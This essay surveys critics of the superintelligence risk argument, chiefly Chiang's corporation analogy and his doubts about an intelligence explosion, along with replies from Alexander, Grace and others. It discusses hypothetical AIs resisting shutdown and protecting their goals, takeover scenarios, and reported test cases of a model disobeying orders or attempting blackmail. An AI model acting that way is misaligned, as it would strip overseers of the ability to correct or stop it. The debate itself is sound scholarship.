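# Critics of AI Risk Arguments from Outside Computer Science: Their Objections and How They Were Received

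## The superintelligence argument and the critics who came from elsewhere

In the literature on AI risk, a superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. The superintelligence argument holds that people may build such a machine, that nothing guarantees its goals would match theirs, and that with the wrong goal it could destroy humanity without malice. A British statistician published an early version of the argument in 1965. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

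Since at least the early 2010s, a loose group of novelists, essayists, psychologists and journalists has argued that the case for superintelligence risk is mistaken, though they disagree about where the mistake is.

### The argument in five steps

1. Machines can match human intelligence.
2. They can then exceed it.
3. They may improve themselves, each version designing a better one.
4. Their goals need not be ours.
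5. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gain power.

These ideas came from several people. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of self-improvement, which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised in 1993 as the Singularity. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out the claim about power in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for the claim about goals for much of that decade. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide public.

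The least contested part of the superintelligence argument is the premise that a machine could match a human mind. Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer who opposes the argument, gives one of the clearest accounts of this premise in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published as text on his website, Idle Words. He reasons that minds exist and brains are ordinary matter, so in principle someone could build a mind out of other parts. The physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects that quantum effects in the brain contribute to thought, would object, as would anyone who believes that a mind needs a soul, but Cegłowski expects most people to accept the premise.

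He also doesn't think that human intelligence marks a natural limit. Evolution produced the cheetah but had no direct path to the motorcycle, and engineers may be able to build minds that evolution could never reach. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the whole case, notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It adds that the width of the birth canal held back the growth of the human brain, whereas a company can often get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human player after three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weak evidence about science or politics, but this step of the argument requires only that the human level not be a ceiling. Raw speed might not be enough to get far above that level.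 Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity could design a better machine than they could, and the better machine could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call the loop that would drive it recursive self-improvement. Good thought that human survival depended on building the first such machine early, but he attached the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge complained that Good never pursued what would follow if it were not.

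The argument can be made without an intelligence explosion, though critics have focused much of their effort on it. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on the forum that Yudkowsky co-founded, says that in a heavily automated society, a machine barely past the human level might be able to take over with a fairly narrow trick. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the novelist and English professor Lee Konstantinou reports that Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, also puts less weight on runaway self-improvement. Without an explosion, the danger would probably come more slowly and people would have more chances to correct their mistakes. Giving up the explosion would therefore be a large concession, but it would not change the claims about goals and power.

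### Goals and power

People tend to assume that a very intelligent being would also be wise, or would at least want roughly what we want. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) mocked this assumption using old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently not considered whether a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

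The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012) named it in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his defence depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. A critic who replies that a truly intelligent machine would recognise a foolish goal is using a broader sense of intelligence, one that includes judging goals. Bostrom can accept that sense and still worry about a machine that plans well but has a foolish goal.

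He also limits the thesis to which minds are possible, and says outright that it does not make any given goal easy to build in. The thesis removes a reason for reassurance but is not a prediction by itself. Even sceptics tend to accept this much. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps he denied, Caplan (2016) immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The claim about power originated in a simple example. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no chess, so it has reason to prevent that. A better algorithm would improve all its future games, so it has reason to rewrite itself. But if the rewriting changed its goal, its future self might not play chess at all, so it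 has reason to protect the goal. It also has reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would improve its chess, and its goal doesn't require it to care whose they are. No one programmed the robot to do any of this. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while at some of his lectures red-faced audience members had stood up and shouted at him.

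Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that capable systems with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because of what happens if they don't. He also admits exceptions. Sea squirts, for example, don't keep seeking more intelligence. Once the larva has attached itself to a good rock, it digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs much.

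Konstantinou thinks the argument goes wrong at this point by treating "seeks power" as if it meant "seeks as much power as possible". Someone who wants to cross the street has no reason to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly more convenient. Bostrom's paper gives a partial answer. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more and more resources to keep checking that it had made them properly, provided it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. That condition is important. People leave the city alone because conquest is expensive and dangerous and they have other things to do, and Bostrom himself says that an agent with rivals of similar strength, or without an easy way to expand, may not find expansion worthwhile. Konstantinou seems to be right about agents of that kind. The worry about unlimited acquisition applies to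 a machine so far ahead of everyone that it could take things with almost no effort or risk.

The five steps also do not explain why anyone should expect a machine to have a terrible goal, even if it could have one. MIRI answers that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals in, and that training can reward behaviour without anyone being able to see what goal produces it. Its analogy is natural selection, which favoured reproduction and nutritious food but produced creatures with a taste for sugar who went on to invent junk food. Konstantinou finds the analogy unconvincing. He says that human tastes have a traceable history, and that MIRI risks confusing the vast range of possible preferences with the preferences AI systems are likely to have. He does grant that current systems flatter their users, and that Anthropic has contrived test scenarios in which its model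 Claude disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees. This part of the argument is probably the most open to evidence, because defining intelligence cannot settle how well training works.

### The paperclip example

The best-known illustration of the argument appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change that goal. Paperclips suit the example because people don't have strong feelings about them, so the reader can focus on why the superintelligence would be dangerous. People are made of matter the factories could use, and they might also interfere.

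LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with first using the paperclip example, on a mailing list, but he meant something different by it. In his version, nobody asks for paperclips. The programmers give the machine a sensible goal, but its internal processes produce a different one that looks arbitrary to us. Safety researchers call the mistake in Bostrom's version a failure of outer alignment (people chose the wrong goal) and the one in Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment (the machine didn't adopt the goal they chose). The obvious retort, that one should simply not order a godlike machine to make paperclips, therefore answers only Bostrom's version.

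Retellings of Bostrom's paperclip example have added to it. In the version on Idle Words, the computer "becomes sentient" and kills people for the iron in their blood. Bostrom's example does not require sentience, and he left open whether such a machine would have any inner life. Believing that machines will never be conscious is therefore no reason to reject the example.

### The critics

An outside critic is a critic of AI risk arguments whose reputation rests on something other than computer science research. Some cases are borderline. Cegłowski writes software for a living and speaks of Silicon Valley as his own industry, but he does not do AI research, and MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) introduces him as a web developer. Steven Pinker is a cognitive scientist, and his field has long treated the mind as a kind of computer. Charles Stross and Ted Chiang have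 computer science degrees but are known for their fiction. All four count as outside critics under this definition. That does not discredit their objections, since many early proponents of the argument had no computer science training, and opponents once used this against those proponents, as Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* recalls.

Stross, a British science fiction novelist, published "Three Arguments Against the Singularity" on his blog in 2011, and in a 2017 lecture he described corporations as slow artificial intelligences. Bruce Sterling, an American founder of cyberpunk fiction, wrote in 2013 that self-aware machines were no closer twenty years after Vinge's essay. Pinker argued in 2015, and again in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Cegłowski gave his talk in October 2016, and two months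 later the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow endorsed it on Boing Boing (2016), calling the idea of apocalyptic superintelligence "fundamentally evidence-free". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denied in a 2017 essay that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could surpass us. Chiang, an American writer of science fiction stories, argued in 2017 that the superintelligence Silicon Valley fears resembles its own capitalism, and in 2021 that computers will not make themselves smarter.

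Philip Ball, a British science writer and former editor at *Nature*, surveyed possible kinds of mind, including artificial ones, in *The Book of Minds* (2022). The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that talk of doom helps AI companies sell their products. Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, attacked the industry's visions of the future in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Konstantinou, Becker then called Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots" in *The Atlantic*.

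### Two ways of judging a strange claim

Cegłowski tells a story on Idle Words before he argues with anyone. People in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You talk for an hour, and they answer every question. On the inside view, which judges a claim by its own mechanism, you ought to be convinced. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the beads, the remote compound and the speaking in unison, and you close the door. Cegłowski knows that he is easily persuaded. Late-night radio about alien abductions used to make him pull over under a street light. He suspects that very clever people are also easy to persuade, in their own way.

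This is sensible, since cranks can win arguments. But forecasters mean something stricter by the outside view. They ask how similar claims have turned out, and the robes in the parable are not evidence of that. The talk's opening example also fits the parable poorly. Cegłowski recounts that in 1945 physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They took the inside view, working through the nuclear reactions, and concluded that it would not. He says they could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved. The contrast with AI is fair, since nobody has such laws for it, but that ignorance does not favour the reassuring answer. MIRI replied to the parable that a crankish look is useful evidence only until one has heard the arguments, which should then count for most. That is little help to people who doubt their own ability to judge arguments.

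MIRI counted eleven inside-view and eleven outside-view objections in the talk. For the critics as a group, it is more useful to sort the objections by whether they concern the machine, the believers or the story.

Objections about the machine are object-level, meaning they address the risk itself. Examples include Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions and Cegłowski's remark that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. If such an objection succeeds, the danger is smaller than the superintelligence argument claims, regardless of who raised the objection or why.

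Some objections are about the believers' faith, money, vanity, or neglect of present harms. Cegłowski calls the belief a religion and sees an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman. Merchant's charge that doom sells is another objection of this kind. These objections could all be true even if the believers are right about the machine, and treating them as a refutation is the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. They still bear on how far to trust the believers, which matters a good deal to a reader who cannot check the argument alone. Public criticism tends to be of this kind, at least as the worried side hears it. *Why Worry?*, a 2023 editorial by editors at Asterisk magazine who share the fear, lists five of the critics' questions, and only one of them, how a computer program is supposed to take over anything physical, is about the machine.

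Some critics object to the story itself, saying that the scenario is science fiction or that its vividness makes it feel more probable than it is. Cegłowski offers, as a vaccine, a parody in which a joke-telling robot rewrites itself over a weekend until it is so funny that everyone who talks to it dies laughing. Konstantinou's review is subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction". Yudkowsky and Soares do tell a story in their book about an AI named Sable, but they say that only its ending is a prediction.

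A few objections belong to more than one class. When Stross calls a corporation a slow AI, or Chiang finds Silicon Valley's own habits in the imagined machine, they are explaining where the fear came from. They also claim that something very like the machine already exists and that people have lived alongside it for a long time.

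## The objection that superintelligence is a portrait of the corporation

Chiang (2017) set out his version of this idea in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay published by BuzzFeed that December. In the summer, Elon Musk had told a meeting of American state governors that AI put human civilisation at risk. A few months before that, in *Vanity Fair*, he had described a strawberry-picking AI that keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually decides that the best plan is to destroy civilisation and turn the earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. The story is essentially Bostrom's paperclip factory with strawberries in place of paperclips. Most people find such stories absurd, and Chiang asked why so many technologists do not.

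Chiang answered that technologists who fear superintelligence already work for organisations that behave this way. The strawberry-picking AI grows exponentially and wipes out its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is what every startup would like to do. He joked that if the AI were pitching to investors, it could present the strawberry fields as a "disruption of global land use policy". Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. In the AI stories nobody can switch the machine off, which reminded Chiang of an industry that had treated its freedom from government as an axiom since the 1990s.

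Psychologists use the word "insight" for a patient's awareness of being ill, and Chiang extends it to the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour. He thinks this would be the best test of whether an AI had reached human-level thought. He used to be puzzled that the AIs in these stories could solve problems no human could but never considered whether what they were doing was a good idea, until he realised that corporations don't consider this either. The people who run them presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

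The objection combines three claims: that corporations behave like the AIs in the stories, that technologists fear those AIs because they are projecting their own habits onto them, and that the fear is therefore unfounded. Chiang is least explicit about the third, but he does explain the fear in order to dismiss it. He accepts that the fears are probably sincere and adds, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". On its own, this means only that sincerity isn't proof. But he goes on to say that the fears reflect technologists' inability to imagine moderation as a virtue, and that recent advances such as AlphaGo Zero do not make him worry about superintelligence.

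### Corporations as slow AI

The likeness between corporations and dangerous AIs has the most support of the three, and people with very different views of AI risk had noticed it before Chiang. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the risk of a robot takeover very small, but he wrote that corporations are artificial intelligent beings that already share the planet with people, who need ways to make them behave responsibly. *The UFAI among us*, an undated LessWrong post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", described the corporation as an AI with people for components, and as not very well designed, because corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, considered what might happen if companies automated themselves completely.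 He compared the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to make weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory where they mine more resources.

Stross worked out the comparison in the most detail, in a lecture called "Dude, You Broke the Future!" that he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig later in December 2017. He told a reader afterwards that he was halfway through writing the lecture when he came across Chiang's essay. Stross (2017) described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" and so dated the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, the year Parliament set up a register of British companies.

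Stross then applied instrumental convergence to companies. Whether they sell electric cars, beer or life insurance, they all need revenue as a mammal needs to breathe, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a rival. Sometimes it is easier for a company to bend the rules in its favour than to sell more. He thought carmakers came close to being a paperclip maximiser when combined with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, though not on their own. He counted the deaths of about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of the drive to sell cars.

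Stross also noted limits to the comparison. The AI in the paperclip story has one goal, while a real company pursues profit and expansion alongside its official purpose and has to accommodate whoever is in charge. Governments can also restrain a company. Seat belts were not standard in cars in the 1950s, and regulation changed that. But regulation fails when the regulators come from the industry they regulate, or when a technology changes too fast for them. When the European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, websites already had many other ways to track people.

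Stross reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Chiang. He uses the corporation as a model for understanding machines, and it makes him more worried about them. He dismisses the Singularity and sees little sign that self-directed, human-like AI is coming. But he argues that if the law struggles with corporations, which he calls slow AIs, it will do worse with fast ones. He predicts that software will bring propaganda aimed at individual voters, convincing fake video, apps tuned to be addictive, and apps that lead mobs to their victims.

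Some readers objected to singling out corporations. The Slate Star Codex commenter Nornagest at first found Stross's idea insightful, but then "realized how much motivated reasoning you need" to pick on companies alone. Another commenter pointed out that a totalitarian state is also very good at making a whole society serve one goal. This is a reasonable complaint about Chiang, who writes as if capitalism were the only system that behaves this way. It has less force against *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), an article in *The Economist* in which the political scientist Farrell and the statistician Shalizi widened the comparison.

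A shoggoth is a monster from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft, a shapeless artificial servant that rebelled against its makers. People in AI had taken to drawing chatbots as shoggoths hiding behind a smiley face. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries and call them the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), a longer version on the blog Crooked Timber, explained what these systems have in common. A battery maker needs to know only what lithium costs, not how anyone mines it, because the price sums up more knowledge than any one person could hold. A bureaucracy similarly reduces detailed local knowledge to a few categories that a distant official can use. Nobody could run a modern society without such systems, but they cannot care about individual people, and they look monstrous to someone who has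 just lost a job or whom an official has put in the wrong category.

Shalizi had been thinking along these lines for years. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that the Singularity had already happened, that it was usually called the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He listed what people expect from a Singularity, including unpredictable technological growth and a profound, disorienting change in human life, and said that each had already occurred.

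Farrell then draws the same conclusion as Chiang. He writes that anyone who properly understands the older systems will stop worrying about the Singularity, and that fantasies of machine revolt "tell us more about their authors" than about real problems. But he also says that machine-learning systems will not rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. The phrase "or any less" is a large qualification, because by his account those systems transformed human society whether or not the people in it wanted them to.

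### The charge of projection

Many readers took projection to be Chiang's main point, although he never uses the word. Boing Boing's headline for the essay called Musk's fear of runaway AI a projection of "his repressed terror of runaway corporations". The site's post on Stross's lecture, *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017), attributed the same diagnosis to Stross, which stretches what he said. He comes closest in the text of the lecture when he calls Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind", but that accuses Musk of missing a resemblance and doesn't explain where his fear came from.

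The best-known reply is *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). Alexander admired Chiang's fiction but not this essay. He wrote that in his own practice he was very reluctant to conclude that a patient was projecting unless he knew the patient very well. He had seen amateurs hear a woman say she thought her husband hated their children, decide that she unconsciously hated them herself, and then be shocked when the husband turned out to be abusing them. He thought Chiang should have been more careful about diagnosing a whole region of California, given how hard it is to diagnose one person.

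His other complaint was that anyone can find a resemblance between a theory and the people who hold it. He made up some of his own as parody. In one, superstar physicists help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, so when they imagine outer space, they imagine stars that suck in everything around them. Black holes exist anyway. Because such resemblances are so easy to find, finding one should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a theory is true.

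Alexander also argued that Chiang had the history wrong. The theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Good's 1965 paper strengthens the point, since Good wrote it decades before Facebook existed and could not have been projecting that company's habits onto AI.

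This refutes the idea that Silicon Valley invented the fear of superintelligence, but it doesn't fully answer Chiang's opening question of why technologists find the story convincing when most people think it absurd. The idea could have begun in Oxford and still appeal especially to people who recognise it from work. Showing that would require evidence that technologists who are ruthless in business fear AI more than their gentler colleagues do, and Chiang offers none. One of his own examples suggests the opposite. He rejects the theory that tech companies spread the fear on purpose to distract the public, on the grounds that Mark Zuckerberg is "actually pretty complacent about AI". But Zuckerberg ran the company whose motto Chiang quotes, so he ought to have the fear if running such a company produces it.

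The projection claim is therefore a guess about psychology with little evidence behind it. Even if it were confirmed, it would only explain why some rich men believe in the danger. Treating that explanation as a reason to disbelieve in the danger would be the genetic fallacy.

### Whether the likeness is reassuring

Without the claim about projection, Chiang's argument needs the likeness between corporations and superintelligence to show that AI is not a threat. Alexander thought this a very strange use of an analogy. He said that companies and superintelligences share some features because both are optimisers, systems that push relentlessly towards a goal. He compared Chiang to someone who observes that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declares that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build one. If anything, stars show that fusion works. In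 the same way, a corporation that harms people while chasing revenue shows that a capable system can pursue a goal at odds with human welfare. A commenter called komponisto added that the likeness would count against the danger of AI only if capitalism were not dangerous, which is the opposite of what Chiang argues.

Alexander was less thorough about the rest of Chiang's essay. When a reader named Sniffnoy said he hadn't answered Chiang on the object level, he replied, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it", and linked to an introduction to the subject he had written earlier. Another reader found the post no more convincing than a request to trust its author, because Alexander repeatedly restated Chiang's argument as something silly and then refuted that version. The criticism is partly fair. In his longest comparison, Alexander imagines a writer who dismisses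 global warming because Hollywood stars worry about it and Hollywood has a harassment problem. The comparison exposes the bad inference. But he admits that the example seems more blatant than Chiang's only because his readers already believe in global warming, and he gave readers who weren't confident in the case for AI risk no reason to be.

Chiang makes two short arguments about the machine itself. One is that superintelligence is so vague an idea that people could picture it in almost any form "with equal justification", such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems that humans can't follow. Sniffnoy identified this as the object-level argument. One person replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, Chiang has no grounds for supposing that most of them are safe. Another said that if he cared only about proving theorems, and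 had the power, he would turn the atoms in a person's body into part of his own brain to prove better ones. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, and it answers the mathematician example fairly well, at least if the machine is so far ahead of everyone that it can take things with almost no effort or risk.

Chiang's other argument is that a superintelligent AI ought to have the insight that a planet of strawberry fields "isn't actually in its or anyone else's best interests". People can have this kind of realisation because they care about more than one thing. Someone who has sacrificed everything to a career may still care about family, health or friendship, and so be grateful when a friend points out the sacrifice. The strawberry picker cares only about strawberries, so it could examine its conduct honestly and conclude that things were going well.

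Chiang's own example adds to the difficulty. He says that the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but that the corporations carry on regardless. Alexander makes the same observation about Facebook, which consists entirely of people who know that offline friendships matter but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Chiang's essay criticizes people who rely on the orthogonality thesis, yet his example is a good everyday illustration of it, because the people in a corporation can understand human values without the corporation acting on those values.

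The likeness can support a better argument for reassurance than Chiang's. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts suggests that the standard argument for AI risk proves too much. Corporations can do things that no individual can, and they pursue goals that are not humanity's. If those facts were enough to make catastrophe likely, people should expect one from corporations, and most people don't.

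One of several replies, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The worst danger should come from the most powerful AIs, so the fair comparison is with the most powerful human institutions, and the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. This comparison is less comforting, because humanity survived its bureaucracies but survival is a low standard. Farrell and Shalizi themselves mention a terrible case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, their 2026 account of how AI resembles older institutions. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death.

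Corporations also have an internal check that an AI might lack. A commenter on Grace's essay noted that the people in a corporation can refuse to go along with something monstrous or tell a newspaper about it, whereas an AI can keep a secret without relying on anyone else. Corporations are also clever only in a particular way. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster, groups that combine many minds, and minds that think better. Companies come closest to the second, but even there Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for something much more powerful than any existing group. One of Alexander's readers asked whether Amazon's employees could together beat AlphaGo Zero at Go, and his opponent answered that a company the size of Alphabet could do it by building an AI.

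Grace's argument still shows that the wrong goals alone are not enough to cause a catastrophe, because many powerful organisations have had them while rivals, laws and their own staff kept them in check. The case for AI risk therefore depends on reasons to think that a machine could escape such checks, and Chiang's essay doesn't address whether one could.

Farrell and Shalizi have a different reason for calm that does not depend on the likeness. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science*, that treating large models as intelligent agents is a basic mistake. The models summarise what people have written, as prices summarise what people know about supply. In the 2026 paper, Farrell and Shalizi add that language models are not optimisers. An optimising procedure adjusts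 a model during training, but the finished model does not necessarily optimise anything. The paper cites research which found that models tend to become a "hot mess" the longer they reason.

This is a substantive argument, and if Farrell and Shalizi are right about the models, the strawberry picker is a poor guide to them. But the argument is in tension with their own history, in which markets and bureaucracies also have no intentions and yet destroyed older and more intimate ways of living. A company is not a strict optimiser either. Farrell and Shalizi build on the work of Herbert Simon, who taught that people and organisations usually settle for what is good enough, and Uber pushed drivers into bad loans without needing to be a perfect maximiser. Developers already run language models as agents on open-ended tasks, so experiments can test how consistently such agents pursue a goal and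 whose goal it is.

### What Chiang was worried about

Several of Alexander's critics thought he had misread the essay, which they took to be about capitalism, with the billionaires' fear as Chiang's way into the subject. Within days, Salon (2017) had also presented it as an essay about whether predatory capitalism might destroy life on earth. Alexander had come across it under a different headline, according to which the real danger to civilisation wasn't AI but runaway capitalism. A reader of that headline could easily treat the two as rival dangers.

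The critics are right that Chiang is mainly interested in corporations. He says that he is "far more concerned" about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence, and he ends by asking companies to behave better than the AIs they fear. But the critics can't explain away his statements that the fear doesn't reflect a real threat. One of Alexander's readers made the argument more carefully, comparing people who worry about superintelligence and ignore modern capitalism to people who worry about asteroids while living in an unstable building in an earthquake zone. That is an argument about priorities, and it could be correct even if superintelligence is a real danger. But it requires some estimate of how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be, and Chiang gives none for AI.

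Chiang's later work relies much less on the likeness between superintelligence and the corporation. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology". Two years later, in the *New Yorker* essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", he compared AI to the management consultancy. According to a summary by NAB Amplify, a trade publication for broadcasters, he remained unconvinced that an AI would develop goals of its own and stop people turning it off, but thought AI dangerous because it would strengthen capitalism, concentrating wealth and taking power away from workers. TIME's *Ted Chiang*, a profile of him, quotes him asking what the point of greater efficiency is if the savings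 all go to shareholders.

The objection in 2017 was that technologists were unknowingly describing themselves when they described a dangerous AI. By 2023 it had become a claim that AI was a tool their companies used. The later claim is easier to defend, because it needs no theory about anyone's unconscious and people can check it against wages, profits and employment. It also does little to rebut the superintelligence argument, since a machine could make shareholders richer for years and still be dangerous later for the reasons Bostrom gave.

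The remedies overlap only in part. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recommends that governments make AI companies pay their environmental costs, tax their profits properly and enforce antitrust law. He acknowledges that these reforms address problems with capitalism that AI is making worse, rather than problems specific to the technology. The reforms would meet much of what Chiang asks for, but they do not address how an engineer could give a machine a safe goal.

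Corporate reforms might still affect who builds a dangerously capable AI, and how hurriedly. A commenter called yodelyak thought this was the best reason to take Chiang seriously. On this reading, Chiang had found one cause of the danger he was trying to dismiss, because the most likely builders are companies that put money first. Making companies less single-minded would also make it less likely that the first such AI was built to serve profit alone.

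## The objection that machines will not make themselves smarter

Chiang returned to superintelligence in March 2021 with "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay in *The New Yorker*. In 2017 he had written mostly about the people who fear superintelligent machines, but this essay was about the machines themselves, particularly the idea of an intelligence explosion. He concluded, as the University of Notre Dame quotes him, that "the more we scrutinize" the assumptions behind that idea, the less plausible it becomes. He didn't claim to have proved that an intelligence explosion can't happen.

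He compared the idea to the ontological argument for the existence of God. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury reasoned that God is by definition the greatest being anyone can conceive of, that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, and that God therefore exists. Most people who hear this suspect a trick, because a definition can't bring anything into existence. Good also started by defining a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

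The comparison is about half right. Good argued only that certain things would follow if someone built the machine, not that it must exist. His first inference is sound, because a machine that beats people at designing machines can design a better one than they can. But that establishes only one improvement. The definition doesn't determine how large later improvements will be, and Good skips over this when he writes "unquestionably."

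### How large the next gain is

A simple model illustrates the gap. Suppose the first round of self-improvement produces a gain of 1, in any unit, and each later round produces k times the gain of the previous one. If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never passes 2, however long the process runs. For any k below 1, the total approaches 1/(1-k), while for k of 1 or more it grows without limit.

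| k | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | no limit |

Physicists also use k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear chain reaction. They can calculate it for a lump of uranium, but nobody can calculate the equivalent for AI. Watching the early rounds may not help much, because after five rounds a process that will eventually stall at 100 looks almost the same as one that will never stall.

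The model counts rounds, and a round can take any amount of time. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, similarly points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner doesn't experience a "wealth explosion". Computing power also grew exponentially, but much faster, at about 60% a year for decades. So a k slightly above 1 could mean slow progress if each round takes years, and a k of 0.9 could still carry a machine well past human ability if the first gain was large and the rounds were short.

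There are reasons to expect k to be low. The novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first posted on Stross's blog, that a sudden takeoff was unlikely even if someone built a strong AI. He pointed to computational chemistry, where researchers have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find the problems hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even in the quickest and crudest methods, it grows with the square of that size. Suppose designing minds is similar, so that a design twice as good takes four times the designing power, and a team builds an AI twice as capable as itself. That AI could build one 2.8 times as capable as the team, the next would reach about 3.4, and the series would never pass 4.

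This is only an analogy, since nobody knows whether designing a mind is as hard as modelling a molecule. People worried about AI risk had little more to go on. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that people often discussed smarter agents producing still smarter ones, but that nobody had modelled it formally. Good, Chiang and Naam were all guessing at the value of k, and Chiang's essay is most useful for the reasons it gives to expect a low one.

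### The clever person and the compiler

Chiang first applies the idea of recursive self-improvement to people. If intelligence could increase itself, someone with an IQ of 300 should be able to work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350. He sees no reason to believe this, since very intelligent people already exist and have not discovered how to make themselves, or their equally intelligent friends, any smarter.

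Prominent safety researchers do not seem to have answered the essay at length, perhaps because they had already answered most of its arguments when others made them. The direct replies came from less well-known writers. One blogger, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objected that Chiang had made the steps too big. Going from 300 to 350 sounds impossible, the blogger argued, but it could be done in fifty steps as small as going from 300 to 301, which does not. This works only if the fiftieth point is about as easy to gain as the first, which amounts to assuming that k is 1, the claim in dispute.

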